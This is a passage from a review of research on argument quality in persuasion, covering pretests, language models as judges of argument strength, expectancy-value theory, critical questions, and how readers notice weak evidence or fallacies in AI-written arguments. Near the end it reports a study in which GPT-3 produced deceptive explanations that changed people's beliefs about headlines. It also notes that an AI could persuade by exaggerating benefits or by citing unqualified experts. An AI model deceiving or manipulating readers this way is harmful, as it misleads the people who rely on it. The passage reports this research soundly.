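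O'Keefe's review weakens the comparison with bachelors, at least where a pretest uses ratings, because something true by definition would hold every time, not 58% of the time. But it also means that researchers who rely on ratings can't be sure that their strong version is more persuasive, let alone better reasoned. The problem is probably smaller for strong and weak versions than for the messages in the review. People who pretest a campaign usually choose between messages that are all meant to work, while Petty and Cacioppo deliberately wrote some arguments to be bad.

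O'Keefe proposes defining the difference between messages by something in the text, such as whether it names the source of its evidence. The difference then exists whether or not readers notice it. Researchers can still collect ratings, but O'Keefe would have them test whether readers' judgments of a message are a step in how it changes their opinions. This approach is much better suited to studying whether AI persuades by reasons. Under the pretest definition, a bad argument whose flaw nobody notices is not weak, so a pretest could never show that readers had missed the flaw. If weakness is defined by the flaw itself, researchers can find out whether readers missed it, which is one of the things they would most like to know about AI persuasion.

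### AI models as judges of strength

Pretesting thousands of messages written by a language model on people is slow, so researchers have started to use other language models as the pretest group. This removes one kind of circularity, because the judge is not one of the people the message is meant to persuade. But a model is useful as a pretest judge only if it reacts to arguments roughly as people do.

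An early test gave encouraging results for the best model of the time. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, took 833 political debates from a website where users had voted for the side with the more convincing arguments, and asked four models to choose a side or call a tie. GPT-4 matched the majority vote 60.5% of the time, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%). Llama 2 matched it 24.9% of the time, less than the 33.3% expected from random answers. All four models are now several generations old. Predicting which side particular voters would agree with after the debate, given some facts about each voter, was harder. GPT-4 was right in 44.4% of cases and human crowdworkers in 39.9%.

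*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) compared a more recent judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with 288 people. A language model wrote the arguments, which all supported a ban on single-use plastics. Each person saw ten pairs from a set of 50 and chose the more persuasive argument in each. The model agreed with the majority on 72% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

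Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a majority averages out the quirks of individuals. If two people agree 56% of the time on a choice between two options, a typical person sides with the majority at most about 67% of the time. So the model was somewhat better than a typical participant at predicting the group, but by less than the 16-point gap between the raw figures. Similarly, in a separate test by Bamberger and colleagues, the model matched the other participants at least as well as a left-out participant did in 84% of cases.

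The low agreement between people matters more for a pretest than the model's score. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the participants scored 0.118. When people disagree this much, "strong" hardly describes the argument, and a different group might have produced quite different labels. The same system wrote all the arguments, so they may have been too similar in quality for people to rank. Bamberger and colleagues tested one judge on one topic, and they measured which argument people chose, not whether anyone's opinion changed. They also controlled for length when analysing the model's judgements, because model judges favour longer texts.

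Labruna and colleagues tested models against recorded changes of mind. They used pairs of replies from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. Only one reply in each pair had earned this credit. When five models scored each reply for persuasiveness without further guidance, they picked the successful reply between 54% and 57% of the time, close to O'Keefe's 58% for human ratings. Guessing would give 50%. Guiding the models through the six strategies improved their predictions. Showing a model both replies together did not help, because the models tended to prefer whichever came second.

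The least favourable result comes from a direct test of strong and weak arguments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials of four published experiments on political opinion. One of these, from 2013, gave people strong or weak arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an American immigration bill. A judge that recognises the difference should rate strong supporting arguments well above weak opposing ones. Only OpenAI's o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 partly reproduced this pattern on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act. Across the conditions of that experiment, the models' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with people's, between 0.23 and 0.52.

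Some of this disagreement may reflect well on the models. Some participants in the 2013 experiment were also told where the political parties stood, and those who heard that the parties were polarised rated arguments in line with their own party. A model that ignored party loyalties would match such ratings poorly even if it judged the arguments well. Another of the four experiments used the same arguments in every condition and changed only the information around them, so the models' failure to track people's ratings there is weak evidence of how well they judge arguments. Several of the models were also small or old, and Pate and colleagues excluded some because they refused to answer too often.

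This doesn't excuse the models' failure to reproduce the strong and weak labels, which did not depend on the parties. But if those labels rest on what people found effective, a model that doesn't reproduce them has failed to predict people's reactions and may still have judged the reasons correctly. We could tell whether it had only by using a standard that relies on neither people's reactions nor the model's.

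## Quality as the desirability and likelihood of claimed consequences

Most arguments for a policy have the same form. Someone claims that the policy will bring something about, and that this would be good. Argumentation theorists call this a pragmatic argument. Šorm (2010), in *The good, the bad and the persuasive*, a dissertation on what makes such arguments strong, sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

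- Action A leads to B.
- B is desirable.
- Therefore, A is desirable.

The arguments for the graduation examination fit this pattern, since each relies on a claimed consequence of the examination, such as better grades or higher starting salaries. Either premise can be false while the other is true. The examination might not raise salaries, or it might reliably produce something that students don't want. Someone can therefore judge how likely A is to lead to B and, separately, how good B would be, without first finding out how readers react.

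### The expectancy-value formula

Psychologists have combined the two questions in a formula, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen made well known in the 1970s. A person's attitude towards a proposal is the sum, over all the consequences the person has in mind, of likelihood times desirability:

attitude = (l₁ × d₁) + (l₂ × d₂) + … + (lₙ × dₙ)

- *Likelihood* (l) is how probable the person thinks it is that the proposal will bring about the consequence, from 0 to 1.
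- *Desirability* (d) is how good the person thinks the consequence would be, here from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

Suppose someone associates three consequences with the congestion charge. The numbers are invented.

| Consequence | Likelihood | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster buses | 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 |
| Cleaner air | 0.8 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Higher costs for low-paid drivers | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
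| Attitude | | | 0.6 |

This person is mildly in favour. A message could make them more favourable by convincing them that faster buses are more likely or a greater benefit than they had thought, or by mentioning a benefit they had not considered. It could also make them less favourable by mentioning a likely consequence that they dislike. One of the weak arguments for the examination was that it would make students more anxious. Students would have found this easy to believe, and according to the formula, believing it should have made them like the examination less.

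The usual names for likelihood and desirability are confusing. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, applied the distinction to Petty and Cacioppo's research and called likelihood "argument strength" and desirability "argument valence". Several later researchers have used the same names. An argument can therefore be called strong because it makes a consequence seem certain, even if nobody wants that consequence.

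Both terms in the formula also describe what a reader believes, not how well the message supports its claims. A reader may think higher salaries are probable because the message cites a good survey, because they already suspected it, or because the writer sounded sure. An experimenter who defined quality by readers' ratings of likelihood and desirability would be using something close to the circular pretest. O'Keefe's remedy works here too, which is to change the text, for instance by replacing the survey with an anecdote, and see whether readers' estimates change.

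### The same gain in two ways

Suppose faster buses are the only consequence a reader has in mind. She rates them +2 but gives them a 0.3 chance. One message reports bus times in several cities before and after they introduced a charge, and her estimate rises to 0.7. Her attitude goes from 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, a gain of 0.8.

Another reader thinks the charge has a 0.5 chance of speeding up the buses, but she expects to save only a couple of minutes, which she values at +1. She then reads a different message, which claims that she will save fifteen minutes on every journey, and she raises the value to +2.6. Her attitude goes from 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3, also a gain of 0.8.

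To assess the evidence from other cities, a reader has to ask whether those cities are like hers, whether anything else changed at the same time, and who did the measuring. She can decide whether she would like an extra fifteen minutes at home just from her own preferences.

But the promise of fifteen minutes also needs checking against the evidence, because a large saving is less probable than a small one. The second reader's attitude rose by 0.8 only because she kept her estimate at 0.5. If she had lowered it to about 0.19, her attitude would not have changed, since 0.19 × 2.6 is about 0.5. A writer can therefore gain support by exaggerating a benefit, as long as readers don't judge it less likely.

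### Students and judges on the examination arguments

Areni and Lutz gave people the strong and weak examination arguments and asked them to rate, on seven-point scales, how good or bad each consequence was and how likely it was to follow. The strong arguments scored higher on desirability, but the two sets did not differ on likelihood. Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had varied only desirability when they meant to vary argument quality as a whole. They also suggested that readers find likelihood harder to judge because it requires them to think about probability and logical coherence.

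In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'*, Renske van Enschot, Lettica Hustinx and Hans Hoeken checked this conclusion by using two judges instead of ordinary readers. The judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, analysed all nine strong and nine weak arguments. They used a method by Peter Jan Schellens and Gerard Verhoeven that sorts arguments into types and lists critical questions for each type. For the argument that grades at Duke University had risen after it introduced the examination, the judges asked whether there was any reason to doubt the rise and whether anything else could plausibly explain it. They found no reason to doubt it, but thought grades might have risen because students stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects.

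The judges classed each answer as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the argument, and the researchers sorted the questions into those about likelihood and those about desirability. The table gives the averages as percentages of all answers but omits the neutral ones.

| Judges' answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, on likelihood | 54.8% | 35.3% |
| Favourable, on desirability | 34.8% | 36.1% |
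| Unfavourable, on likelihood | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Unfavourable, on desirability | 0% | 10.7% |

The strong arguments were better by this standard on both desirability and likelihood, as O'Keefe had supposed. The difference was clearer on likelihood, where the judges gave them more favourable answers as well as fewer unfavourable ones. The judges saw a large difference in likelihood that Areni and Lutz's participants had missed. The Nijmegen researchers inferred that the flaws were there but lay readers did not notice them.

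That is plausible, though the two groups also answered different questions. The judges assessed the support for each consequence, while the participants rated how likely it was. Someone may think a new examination quite likely to make students anxious, however poor the evidence in the message, because they have sat examinations. If enough of the weak arguments named consequences like this, participants would have rated them as likely as those in the strong arguments, even if they saw every flaw.

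### Weakening only the likelihood

The Nijmegen researchers then ran an experiment in which the strong and weak versions promised the same benefits and differed only in the support for their likelihood. The text argued for a compulsory oral examination for students about to graduate. Students read either that their own university would introduce it the following year or that the University of Leiden would do so in about ten years. Both versions named three benefits, and in the weak version the researchers damaged one piece of support for each:

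- *Better grades.* Both versions reported that grades had risen by 34% where the examination existed. The weak version added that the same university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, so the tutorials might have caused the rise.
- *Better teaching.* The strong version cited the Ministry of Education. The weak version cited a teacher at Ghent University, who was vouching for his or her own improvement.
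- *Higher starting salaries.* The strong version gave examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven. The weak version gave one example, from a hotel and catering school.

Sixty students took part, 15 in each of the four groups. After reading, they spent about three minutes listing their thoughts, then rated the examination on scales such as good to bad. Argument quality had no significant effect on these ratings, either overall or among the students whose own university was supposedly introducing the examination. It also did not affect the number of favourable or unfavourable thoughts. Two of the 302 thoughts mentioned the flaws. Students with more favourable thoughts did like the examination more (a correlation of 0.59).

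The last number is the most striking, though a little less so than it looks, because only half of the students had read the flawed version. Probably only about 150 of the thoughts could have mentioned a flaw. A student who noticed that a hotel school isn't a university also might not have thought it worth writing down. Still, two mentions is very few, especially since the researchers had tested the materials in several pilots and considered the flaws easy to see.

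The lack of a difference in opinions is weaker evidence. With 15 students per cell, the experiment compared 30 readers of each version, and a comparison of that size would usually miss a quality effect as small as the one in Many Labs 3. The researchers also left the rest of each argument intact, so the weak version was only somewhat weaker. Their attempt to make the examination matter to half of the students barely succeeded, since the difference in how involved the two groups felt was significant only on a one-sided test, the more lenient kind.

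### Varying both at once

Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006) followed this up with an experiment that varied desirability, likelihood and personal relevance independently. They gave 120 first-year students one of eight versions of an article, supposedly from the university newspaper, about a new oral examination. In the high-desirability versions, the examination would lead to better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. In the low-desirability versions, it would lead to more fear of failure, lectures that lasted a quarter of an hour longer, and more frequent changes of job. The evidence for these consequences was either good, such as figures from a large study, or poor, such as one student's belief that she owed her result to the examination.

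| Rating of the examination, from 1 to 7 | Better version | Worse version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability of consequences | 3.96 | 3.51 | 0.45 |
| Support for their likelihood | 3.87 | 3.60 | 0.27 |

Only the difference in desirability was statistically significant. The students also wrote far more thoughts about desirability (123) than about likelihood (22). Personal relevance did not change the effect of either, contrary to the elaboration likelihood model. But the students who expected to take the examination rated their involvement at only 2.57 out of 5, so perhaps few of them cared enough to read the article closely.

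The estimated effect of likelihood was 60% as large as that of desirability, and with only 120 students, the experiment can't show that the two effects really differ, let alone that only desirability persuades. The expectancy-value formula also suggests that the comparison was unfair to likelihood. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the good consequences at 4.15 and the bad ones at 2.07, or +1.15 and −0.93 if 3 is neutral. Better evidence that the examination leads to higher salaries should make students like it more, but better evidence that it leads to fear of failure should make them like it less. Averaged over the two halves of the experiment, the expected gain from better evidence is therefore only about a tenth of what it would be for the good consequences alone.

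The formula therefore predicts almost no overall effect of likelihood, even among students who weigh the evidence perfectly. The earlier experiment with 60 students avoided this problem because all its benefits were desirable, but it was half the size. Neither experiment satisfactorily tests whether readers use likelihood when they form an opinion.

After students had read the whole article, the researchers asked them how likely the consequences were. Those who had read good evidence gave slightly lower ratings than those who had read poor evidence (2.63 against 2.89), though the difference was not significant. The researchers suspected that students could not remember the evidence by then. They repeated the study with another 120 students, this time stopping after each argument to ask how desirable and how likely its consequence was. The students who read good evidence now gave higher ratings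 (2.91 against 2.55), a small but significant difference. Other work that Hustinx and colleagues cite similarly found that readers could tell strong arguments from weak ones when they saw the arguments alone, but not when other information surrounded them.

### Whether untrained readers can judge likelihood

Researchers from the same Dutch group then asked what standards ordinary people apply to evidence when they do look at it. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm (2014) gave 196 people without training in argumentation 30 claims that some action would have some outcome. Each claim had support from an authority, a causal explanation or an example, and the researchers altered the arguments to break one of nine criteria for good support. For seven of the nine, breaking the criterion weakened the argument. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken,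 Timmers and Schellens (2012) report a parallel experiment with 235 people on claims that a consequence was desirable. People were again sensitive to most of the criteria but not all.

So most people have the standards they need to judge likelihood. Šorm's earlier work with short texts also found that people rated causal arguments that met the criteria as more reasonable than those that broke them, and were more willing to accept their conclusions. The results for arguments from authority were less consistent. When the claim was factual, it mattered whether the source was trustworthy, but not whether the source was an expert in the relevant field. This could matter for messages that rely on impressive names. *The Effects of Argument Structure and Affective Tagging on Product Attitude Formation*, by Munch, Boller and Swasy, found that consumers' beliefs about the claims made for a product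 depended strongly on whether the message had warrants, which are statements that connect the evidence to the claim.

Differences in method may explain why these findings differ from those of the examination studies. In the later Dutch experiments, people read one short argument and said whether they accepted its claim that A leads to B. The examination studies asked readers of a whole article what they thought of A. Poor evidence affects that opinion only if readers notice it while reading about several other things, lower their estimate of how likely A is to lead to B, and change their opinion of A as a result. People could be quite good at the second step and still fail at the first. Šorm also chose claims that people found neither very acceptable nor very unacceptable. On a topic such as immigration, many readers already have a firm view of what a policy will do, and the evidence in a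 message may change it less.

### Desirability and likelihood in AI messages

Suppose researchers ask a language model for a strong and a weak case for the congestion charge, and the strong one persuades more people. If the strong case differs by including claims of greater benefits, the quality effect may come entirely from desirability. Readers would still be responding to reasons in a sense, because a larger benefit, if real, is a better reason to support the charge. But the result would not show that they check whether the claimed benefits are probable. A model can generate a claim of fifteen minutes as easily as a claim of two, so readers who respond only to the size of the claimed benefit are easy to mislead.

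One way to find out is to ask readers of each version to rate the benefit on both scales. Suppose that the averages are a likelihood of 0.6 and a desirability of +2.5 for the strong version, and 0.5 and +1 for the weak one. By the formula, the attitudes are 1.5 and 0.5, so the strong version has an advantage of 1.0. This can be divided as follows:

- Change in likelihood × average desirability = 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.175
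- Change in desirability × average likelihood = 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825

More than four-fifths of the advantage comes from the benefit seeming better, and the rest from its seeming more likely. But the calculation depends on how accurate the ratings are. People who like a proposal for some other reason, such as the message's confident tone, may say its benefits are likely because they like it.

Changing the evidence directly is more reliable. The experimenter would tell the model to promise the same fifteen minutes in both versions, but to support the promise with measured bus times from similar cities in one and a single commuter's impression in the other. The benefit has to be something readers want, since better evidence for an unwelcome consequence should put them off. The experiments described above all used human-written texts, mostly about examinations and for Dutch students, so their results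 may not apply to political messages from a chatbot.

Readers may overlook poor evidence more often with a chatbot than with a printed article, though there are also reasons to expect the opposite. The models in the AI Security Institute's study persuaded more when their answers were full of information, and readers seem to overlook poor evidence in crowded texts. On many topics, people also already agree that the consequence is desirable, so a persuader only has to argue that it is likely. Hustinx and colleagues cite an analysis of about twenty public information brochures, which argued for the likelihood of a consequence more often than for its desirability, because nobody needs persuading that cancer is bad. On the other hand, someone talking to a chatbot can ask how it knows that the buses will be faster, which a student reading a printed article can't do.

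If the version with measured bus times persuaded no better than the version with the commuter's impression, the experimenter could run both again, pausing after each argument to ask readers how likely the benefit is. If readers rate the two differently, they can see the difference in evidence. The experimenter could then check whether they had overlooked it in the full message or had noticed it and supported the charge anyway.

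## Quality judged by the standards of argument theory

An experimenter testing whether readers miss a flaw in an argument needs a way to identify the flaw without asking them. Argument theorists, most of them philosophers and linguists, have drawn up *normative criteria* for this, which are standards of good argument that do not depend on whether it persuades.

### Argument types and critical questions

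Theorists sort arguments into types, or *argumentation schemes*, by how the reason supports the claim. One type cites an expert, and another points to a place where the same thing happened. Each type has its own *critical questions*, like the ones the two judges asked about the examination arguments. An argument is strong if the answers are good and weak if they are bad. The table gives some typical questions, with invented arguments for the congestion charge.

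| Type | Argument | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| From authority | A transport economist says the charge will speed up buses. | Does her expertise cover this subject? Does she gain anything if people believe her? |
| From cause | Traffic will fall because driving will cost more. | Does a higher cost in fact reduce driving? Could something else cancel out the effect? |
| From example | Buses got faster in one city with a charge. | Is that city typical? Did anything else change there at the same time? |
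| From statistics | Buses got faster in 24 of 30 cities with a charge. | Are there enough cities? Is the share large enough to support the claim? |

Two arguments from a British experiment show how the questions work. In the strong one, Dr Powell, a professor of game research at the University of Bath, says that playing computer games improves people's sense of direction. The weak one is identical except that Dr Powell is a professor of linguistics, so only the first professor's expertise covers the subject. Neither argument includes any evidence for the claim or any information about whether Dr Powell gains from it.

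The strong argument passes one question that the weak one fails and does no better on the others, so it is strong only by comparison. Because the wording is otherwise the same, the experimenters know exactly what they changed, which they could not know about the pretested examination arguments. They still can't be sure why a reader prefers the strong version. The reader might think about the professor's expertise, or just notice that "game research" and "computer games" share a word.

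### Arguments that are weak in different ways

Pretests do not distinguish between kinds of weakness. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2019), a review by communication researchers in the Journal of Advertising, analysed the weak arguments used in earlier persuasion experiments. Some promised a less attractive consequence than the strong version did. Others promised something irrelevant to the participants. A third kind promised something undesirable, so it was in effect an argument against the proposal.

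Suppose the strong version of a message says that the congestion charge will make buses ten minutes faster. A weak version could promise one minute, or faster buses in a district none of the readers visit, or fewer parking spaces. All three might draw mostly unfavourable thoughts in a pretest. But an experiment with the one-minute version would measure how much the size of a benefit matters to readers, and one with the parking version would mainly confirm that people dislike losing parking spaces. None would show how readers respond to worse evidence for the same ten minutes. Carpenter's meta-analysis of argument quality presumably averages over differences like these.

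The reviewers recommend using normative criteria instead and give guidelines for doing so. Even with such criteria, the strong and weak versions of an argument can differ in more than one way. Researchers in Sweden used critical questions to write eight pairs of arguments, one about driving lessons for people over 70. The strong version cites an expert on ageing and explains that lessons would refresh older people's knowledge of traffic rules. The weak version cites a cosmologist and says only that lessons would be educational. A reader who prefers the strong version could be responding to either difference.

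### Whether people accept better-supported claims

The computer-game arguments come from an experiment with 237 Americans and 231 Britons. The researchers first asked about 50 other people in each country how probable they found 50 claims. They kept ten per country that people considered neither probable nor improbable, so that evidence could still make a difference. Each participant then rated how probable ten claims were, from 1 to 5. Two claims had good expert evidence, two had poor expert evidence, two had good statistics, two had poor statistics and two had no evidence. The good statistics typically reported an effect in 78% of 314 people, and the poor ones an effect in 35% of 46. Different participants saw different claims without evidence, so the researchers could measure how much each piece of evidence added.

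Good evidence raised the ratings by 0.32 of a point and poor evidence by 0.15, so the quality effect was 0.17 of a point (partial eta squared = 0.05). Poor evidence therefore had nearly half the effect of good evidence, though the researchers point out that a professor's support may still be quite good evidence even when the professor works in the wrong field.

Among the Britons, quality had a partial eta squared of 0.10, and it mattered much more for statistics (0.12) than for experts (0.02). Among the Americans, the effect was not significant (p = 0.08). When the researchers asked directly about expertise, the Americans rated the professors in the relevant field 3.68 out of 5 and the others 2.78, but this difference had little effect on which claims they believed. The researchers could not explain why the Americans responded less, and they think the American results are compatible with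 a small general effect.

The researchers' data, combined with earlier experiments from France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey, support that reading. Some of the French and German samples had shown no significant effect, while a Turkish sample of 307 people had shown one. Across 18 samples with 3,345 people, the average correlation between an argument's quality and acceptance of its claim was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.28). By the usual conversion, that is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between strong and weak arguments, though the conversion is rough, partly because the same people often rated both kinds. The result is still close to the effect that Many Labs 3 found with pretested arguments, a little over a third of a standard deviation.

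Hoeken, in *The impact of argument strength in health communication*, likewise describes the differences in persuasiveness as relatively small, and adds that they occur only if the audience pays attention to the arguments. O'Keefe reports more encouraging evidence in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006). Speakers commonly persuade better when they state their overall position clearly, spell out their evidence and refute counterarguments, all of which theorists recommend. But a speaker can spell out bad evidence as clearly as good evidence, so these findings show that audiences respond to openness about reasons, but don't show how well audiences judge those reasons.

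The American and British experiment, like Šorm's experiments, used claims on which people had no firm view, so argument quality would probably matter less on a topic such as immigration.

### Whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones

Judging an argument is a different task from accepting its claim. Researchers who ask people to judge an argument usually tell them to set aside their own opinions, and people then do quite well.

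Svedholm-Häkkinen, Hietanen and Baron (2024), in *Individual differences in argument strength discrimination*, tested 278 people in Finland. They wrote 80 one-sentence arguments for ten claims, such as that sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote in local elections. Each claim had one strong and one weak argument of each of four types: from consequences, from analogy, from authority and from signs, where some characteristic serves as the reason. Participants rated how well each argument supported its claim, from −2 to +2. The strong arguments averaged 0.19 and the weak ones −1.11, a gap of 1.30. Ten academics who teach or publish on argumentation rated the same arguments, with a gap of 1.61.

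The participants largely agreed with the academics about the weak arguments. They differed mainly by giving the strong ones lower ratings, and they rated the supposedly strong analogies and appeals to authority below the middle of the scale. So these readers were, if anything, too critical. That may be partly because the task invited criticism. The sample may also have contributed, since the researchers recruited people through a Facebook advertisement, student mailing lists and online forums, and about two-thirds had completed higher education.

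People who were good at judging one type of argument tended to be good at judging the others. Those who scored higher on measures of analytic thinking also did better. Four such measures together accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance, after a correction for measurement error. The effort people said they had put in made no difference.

Unlike the Finnish study, *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen, 2024) asked participants what they themselves thought about the claims. In this experiment, 249 people in the UK read 48 arguments about the death penalty, compensation for victims of online fraud and the urgency of action on climate change, and clicked "strong" or "weak" for each. The strong and weak arguments were about equally long.

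| Kind of argument | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| All arguments | 64% |
| Strong for the reader's side, or weak for the other side | 81% |
| Weak for the reader's side | 58% |
| Strong for the other side | 36% |

Guessing would give 50%. The participants were better at admitting that an argument for their own side was weak than at admitting that an argument for the other side was strong. They typically took about four seconds to read and judge an argument. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen suggest that people may have absorbed the standards of good argument so thoroughly that they can often apply them without much deliberate thought. But almost a quarter of the answers came within a second, which is hardly long enough to read a sentence. Excluding those answers made little difference to the results.

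The Swedish researchers tried teaching people the critical questions. They asked 1,217 people to rate how well the premises of six arguments supported their conclusions, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People without instructions gave the strong arguments 0.62 on average and the weak ones 0.48. People who got an explanation of critical questions, with a reminder beside every argument, gave 0.58 and 0.40. They rated both kinds of argument lower, and the gap was only slightly wider, at 0.18 instead of 0.14.

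Whether the subject was political affected the gap more than instructions did. In the group without instructions, the gap was 0.23 for non-political subjects such as house paint and dogs in care homes, but only 0.06 for political ones such as taxes and prison sentences. This fits the British results, but with four pairs of arguments of each kind, the difference may partly reflect how the researchers wrote them.

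These experiments show that people's verdicts agree with the criteria, but not that people use the criteria to reach them. Argument theorists call the first weak *conventional validity* and the second strong conventional validity. In an earlier series of experiments, teenagers judged bad arguments less reasonable than good ones but mostly couldn't explain why. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, therefore interviewed 108 people without training in argumentation. Participants imagined applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter, ranked arguments from strongest to weakest and explained their ranking. They gave general reasons, such as relevance, but also reasons specific to the type of argument, such as expertise for authority and similarity for analogy. The interview made people think harder than they would when reading a message, so it is evidence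 that they have the standards and can apply them, but little evidence of how often they do so unprompted.

### The choice of criteria

The main difficulty with normative criteria is that someone has to choose them, and theorists disagree. Schellens and colleagues note that one well-known classification has over sixty types of argument and another has three. The shorter one puts arguments from authority and from example in the same type. Schellens and colleagues doubted that ordinary people would see them that way and used five types instead.

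Some theorists judge arguments without first sorting them into types. A common general test is that reasons should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Hoffmann and Catrambone consider this test incomplete and propose eight criteria, aiming only to identify arguments that are objectively bad. Bayesian theorists ask how much a reason should raise the probability of the claim. A Bayesian might give the linguist's opinion on computer games a little weight, if professors are more careful than most people about what they assert, whereas the answer to the question about expertise is simply no.

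The choice of questions can change which argument counts as strong. The good statistics in the American and British experiment came from more people and showed the effect in a larger share of them. But neither the good nor the poor statistics compared people who played games with people who didn't, so a critic who asks whether something else caused the improvement could reject both.

Theorists also differ on whether a more attractive consequence makes an argument better. The judges in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* asked whether people really want the claimed consequence, while the questions behind the Finnish study concern only how likely the consequence is. A message claiming that buses will be fifteen minutes faster is therefore a better argument by the judges' standard than one claiming two minutes with equally good evidence, but it is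 no better by the standard behind the Finnish study. On value-laden issues, even raters who use the same questions may answer them differently.

This drawback seems less serious than circularity. A researcher who chooses the question about expertise takes a side in a dispute, but does so openly. Anyone can check which of the two messages fails before opinions are measured, and a critic who prefers other criteria can reclassify the messages and look at the results again. With a pretest, a critic can check only readers' reactions. The result is also less predictable with criteria than with a pretest, as the American sample showed. Researchers could still try several sets of criteria and report the one that gives the result they want, so they should commit to a set in advance.

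These standards still depend partly on readers' reactions. Pragma-dialecticians, the theorists who sort arguments into three types, require their rules to be acceptable to ordinary people as well as useful for settling disagreements. If they dropped every rule that ordinary people rejected, finding that people follow the rules would be less of a discovery. But approval of a general rule, such as that experts should know the subject, is much further from what an experiment measures than approval of a particular message. The flattering message about the congestion charge would do well in a pretest but fail the critical questions.

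### How to instruct an AI to pass or fail a question

An experimenter who asks a language model for "a weak argument for the congestion charge" lets the model choose the weakness. The model might promise a smaller benefit, mention a drawback or write more hesitantly, which would reproduce the mixture that the reviewers found in earlier studies. The instruction should name the critical question instead.

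The experimenter could first ask for a 300-word message in favour of the charge that supports the claim about faster buses with an expert's statement and gives the expert's post and field. The experimenter could then ask for a copy that changes nothing but the field, from transport economics to marine biology. A second pair could keep the expert and change the statistics from thirty cities to two. Separate pairs are useful because readers may care about one question and not another, as the Britons seemed to care more about statistics than about experts. But they require more participants, since each pair differs in only one respect. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 100 readers per version, and detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 400.

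A model may not follow the instructions exactly. It might repair the flaw, for instance by mentioning that the marine biologist once advised a transport ministry. Two people with training in argument analysis should therefore answer all the critical questions for both messages, without knowing which is meant to be weak, and their answers should differ between the messages only on the named question. They should also check that the promised benefits are the same. Length, number of arguments and confidence of tone need checking too, by software or by other raters. If the model invents its experts, the strong version will contain a falsehood even though it passes the question, so it is better for the experimenter to supply real ones. (Readers may also need a separate test for named fallacies, which don't always correspond to a single question.)

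The last check is a *manipulation check*, in which separate readers say whether the expert knows the subject. The researchers in the American and British experiment ran one before their main study, and they changed the professors' fields for one claim because Americans saw no significant difference between the two professors. That suited their purpose, which was to test whether people accept a claim more when the argument for it is better. In a test of AI persuasion, the same change could remove the most important cases. If readers can't see that an expert is unqualified even when asked, an AI could use that expert to persuade them, so the experimenter should keep the pair and report the failed check with the result.

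## Do readers notice fallacies in AI-written arguments?

An argument can cite a qualified expert and sound statistics and still fail if its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Congestion charges always speed up buses, and our city is getting one, so its buses will speed up" is valid, even if charges don't always speed up buses. Most good arguments about policy aren't valid. Figures from thirty cities are good evidence about a thirty-first, but they don't guarantee the same result there, so an argument from them is invalid but not weak.

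A *fallacy* has a more serious fault, because its premises may seem to support its conclusion but do not. The table lists five common fallacies, with invented examples.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | Too few cases for the conclusion | My neighbour sold her car because of the charge, so drivers everywhere will. |
| False cause | Coincidence or sequence taken for a cause | The air got cleaner after the mayor proposed the charge, so her proposal cleaned it. |
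| Appeal to popularity (*ad populum*) | Belief taken for evidence | Most people here think the charge speeds up buses, so it does. |
| Personal attack (*ad hominem*) | The arguer criticised instead of the argument | The man who says the charge hurts shops is a bore, so it doesn't hurt them. |
| Circular claim | The conclusion used as its own reason | The charge is a good policy because bringing it in is the right thing to do. |

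The circular claim is logically valid, because any statement follows from itself, yet it gives nobody a reason to support the charge. Sorting arguments by validity will therefore sometimes give a different result from sorting them by whether they are fallacious. An argument's strength also depends on its conclusion. The popularity of a charge is a poor reason to think that it speeds up buses but a good reason to think that it would win a referendum.

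### Explanations that do not support the verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 Americans each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive either bare verdicts, such as "This is TRUE", or verdicts with explanations. About half of the feedback was honest. In the rest, which was deceptive, the AI called a false headline true or a true one false. Another 610 people did the same with trivia statements.

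The researchers generated the explanations by giving a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a headline and the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" to complete. They broke each explanation into premises and judged whether these, if true, would guarantee the verdict. For a headline about the American television channel Newsmax planning to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump, GPT-3 wrote that the channel had been a vocal supporter of Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true of a channel with no plans to expand, so the explanation is invalid by the researchers' definition. They discarded explanations at random until valid and invalid ones were roughly balanced, leaving 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

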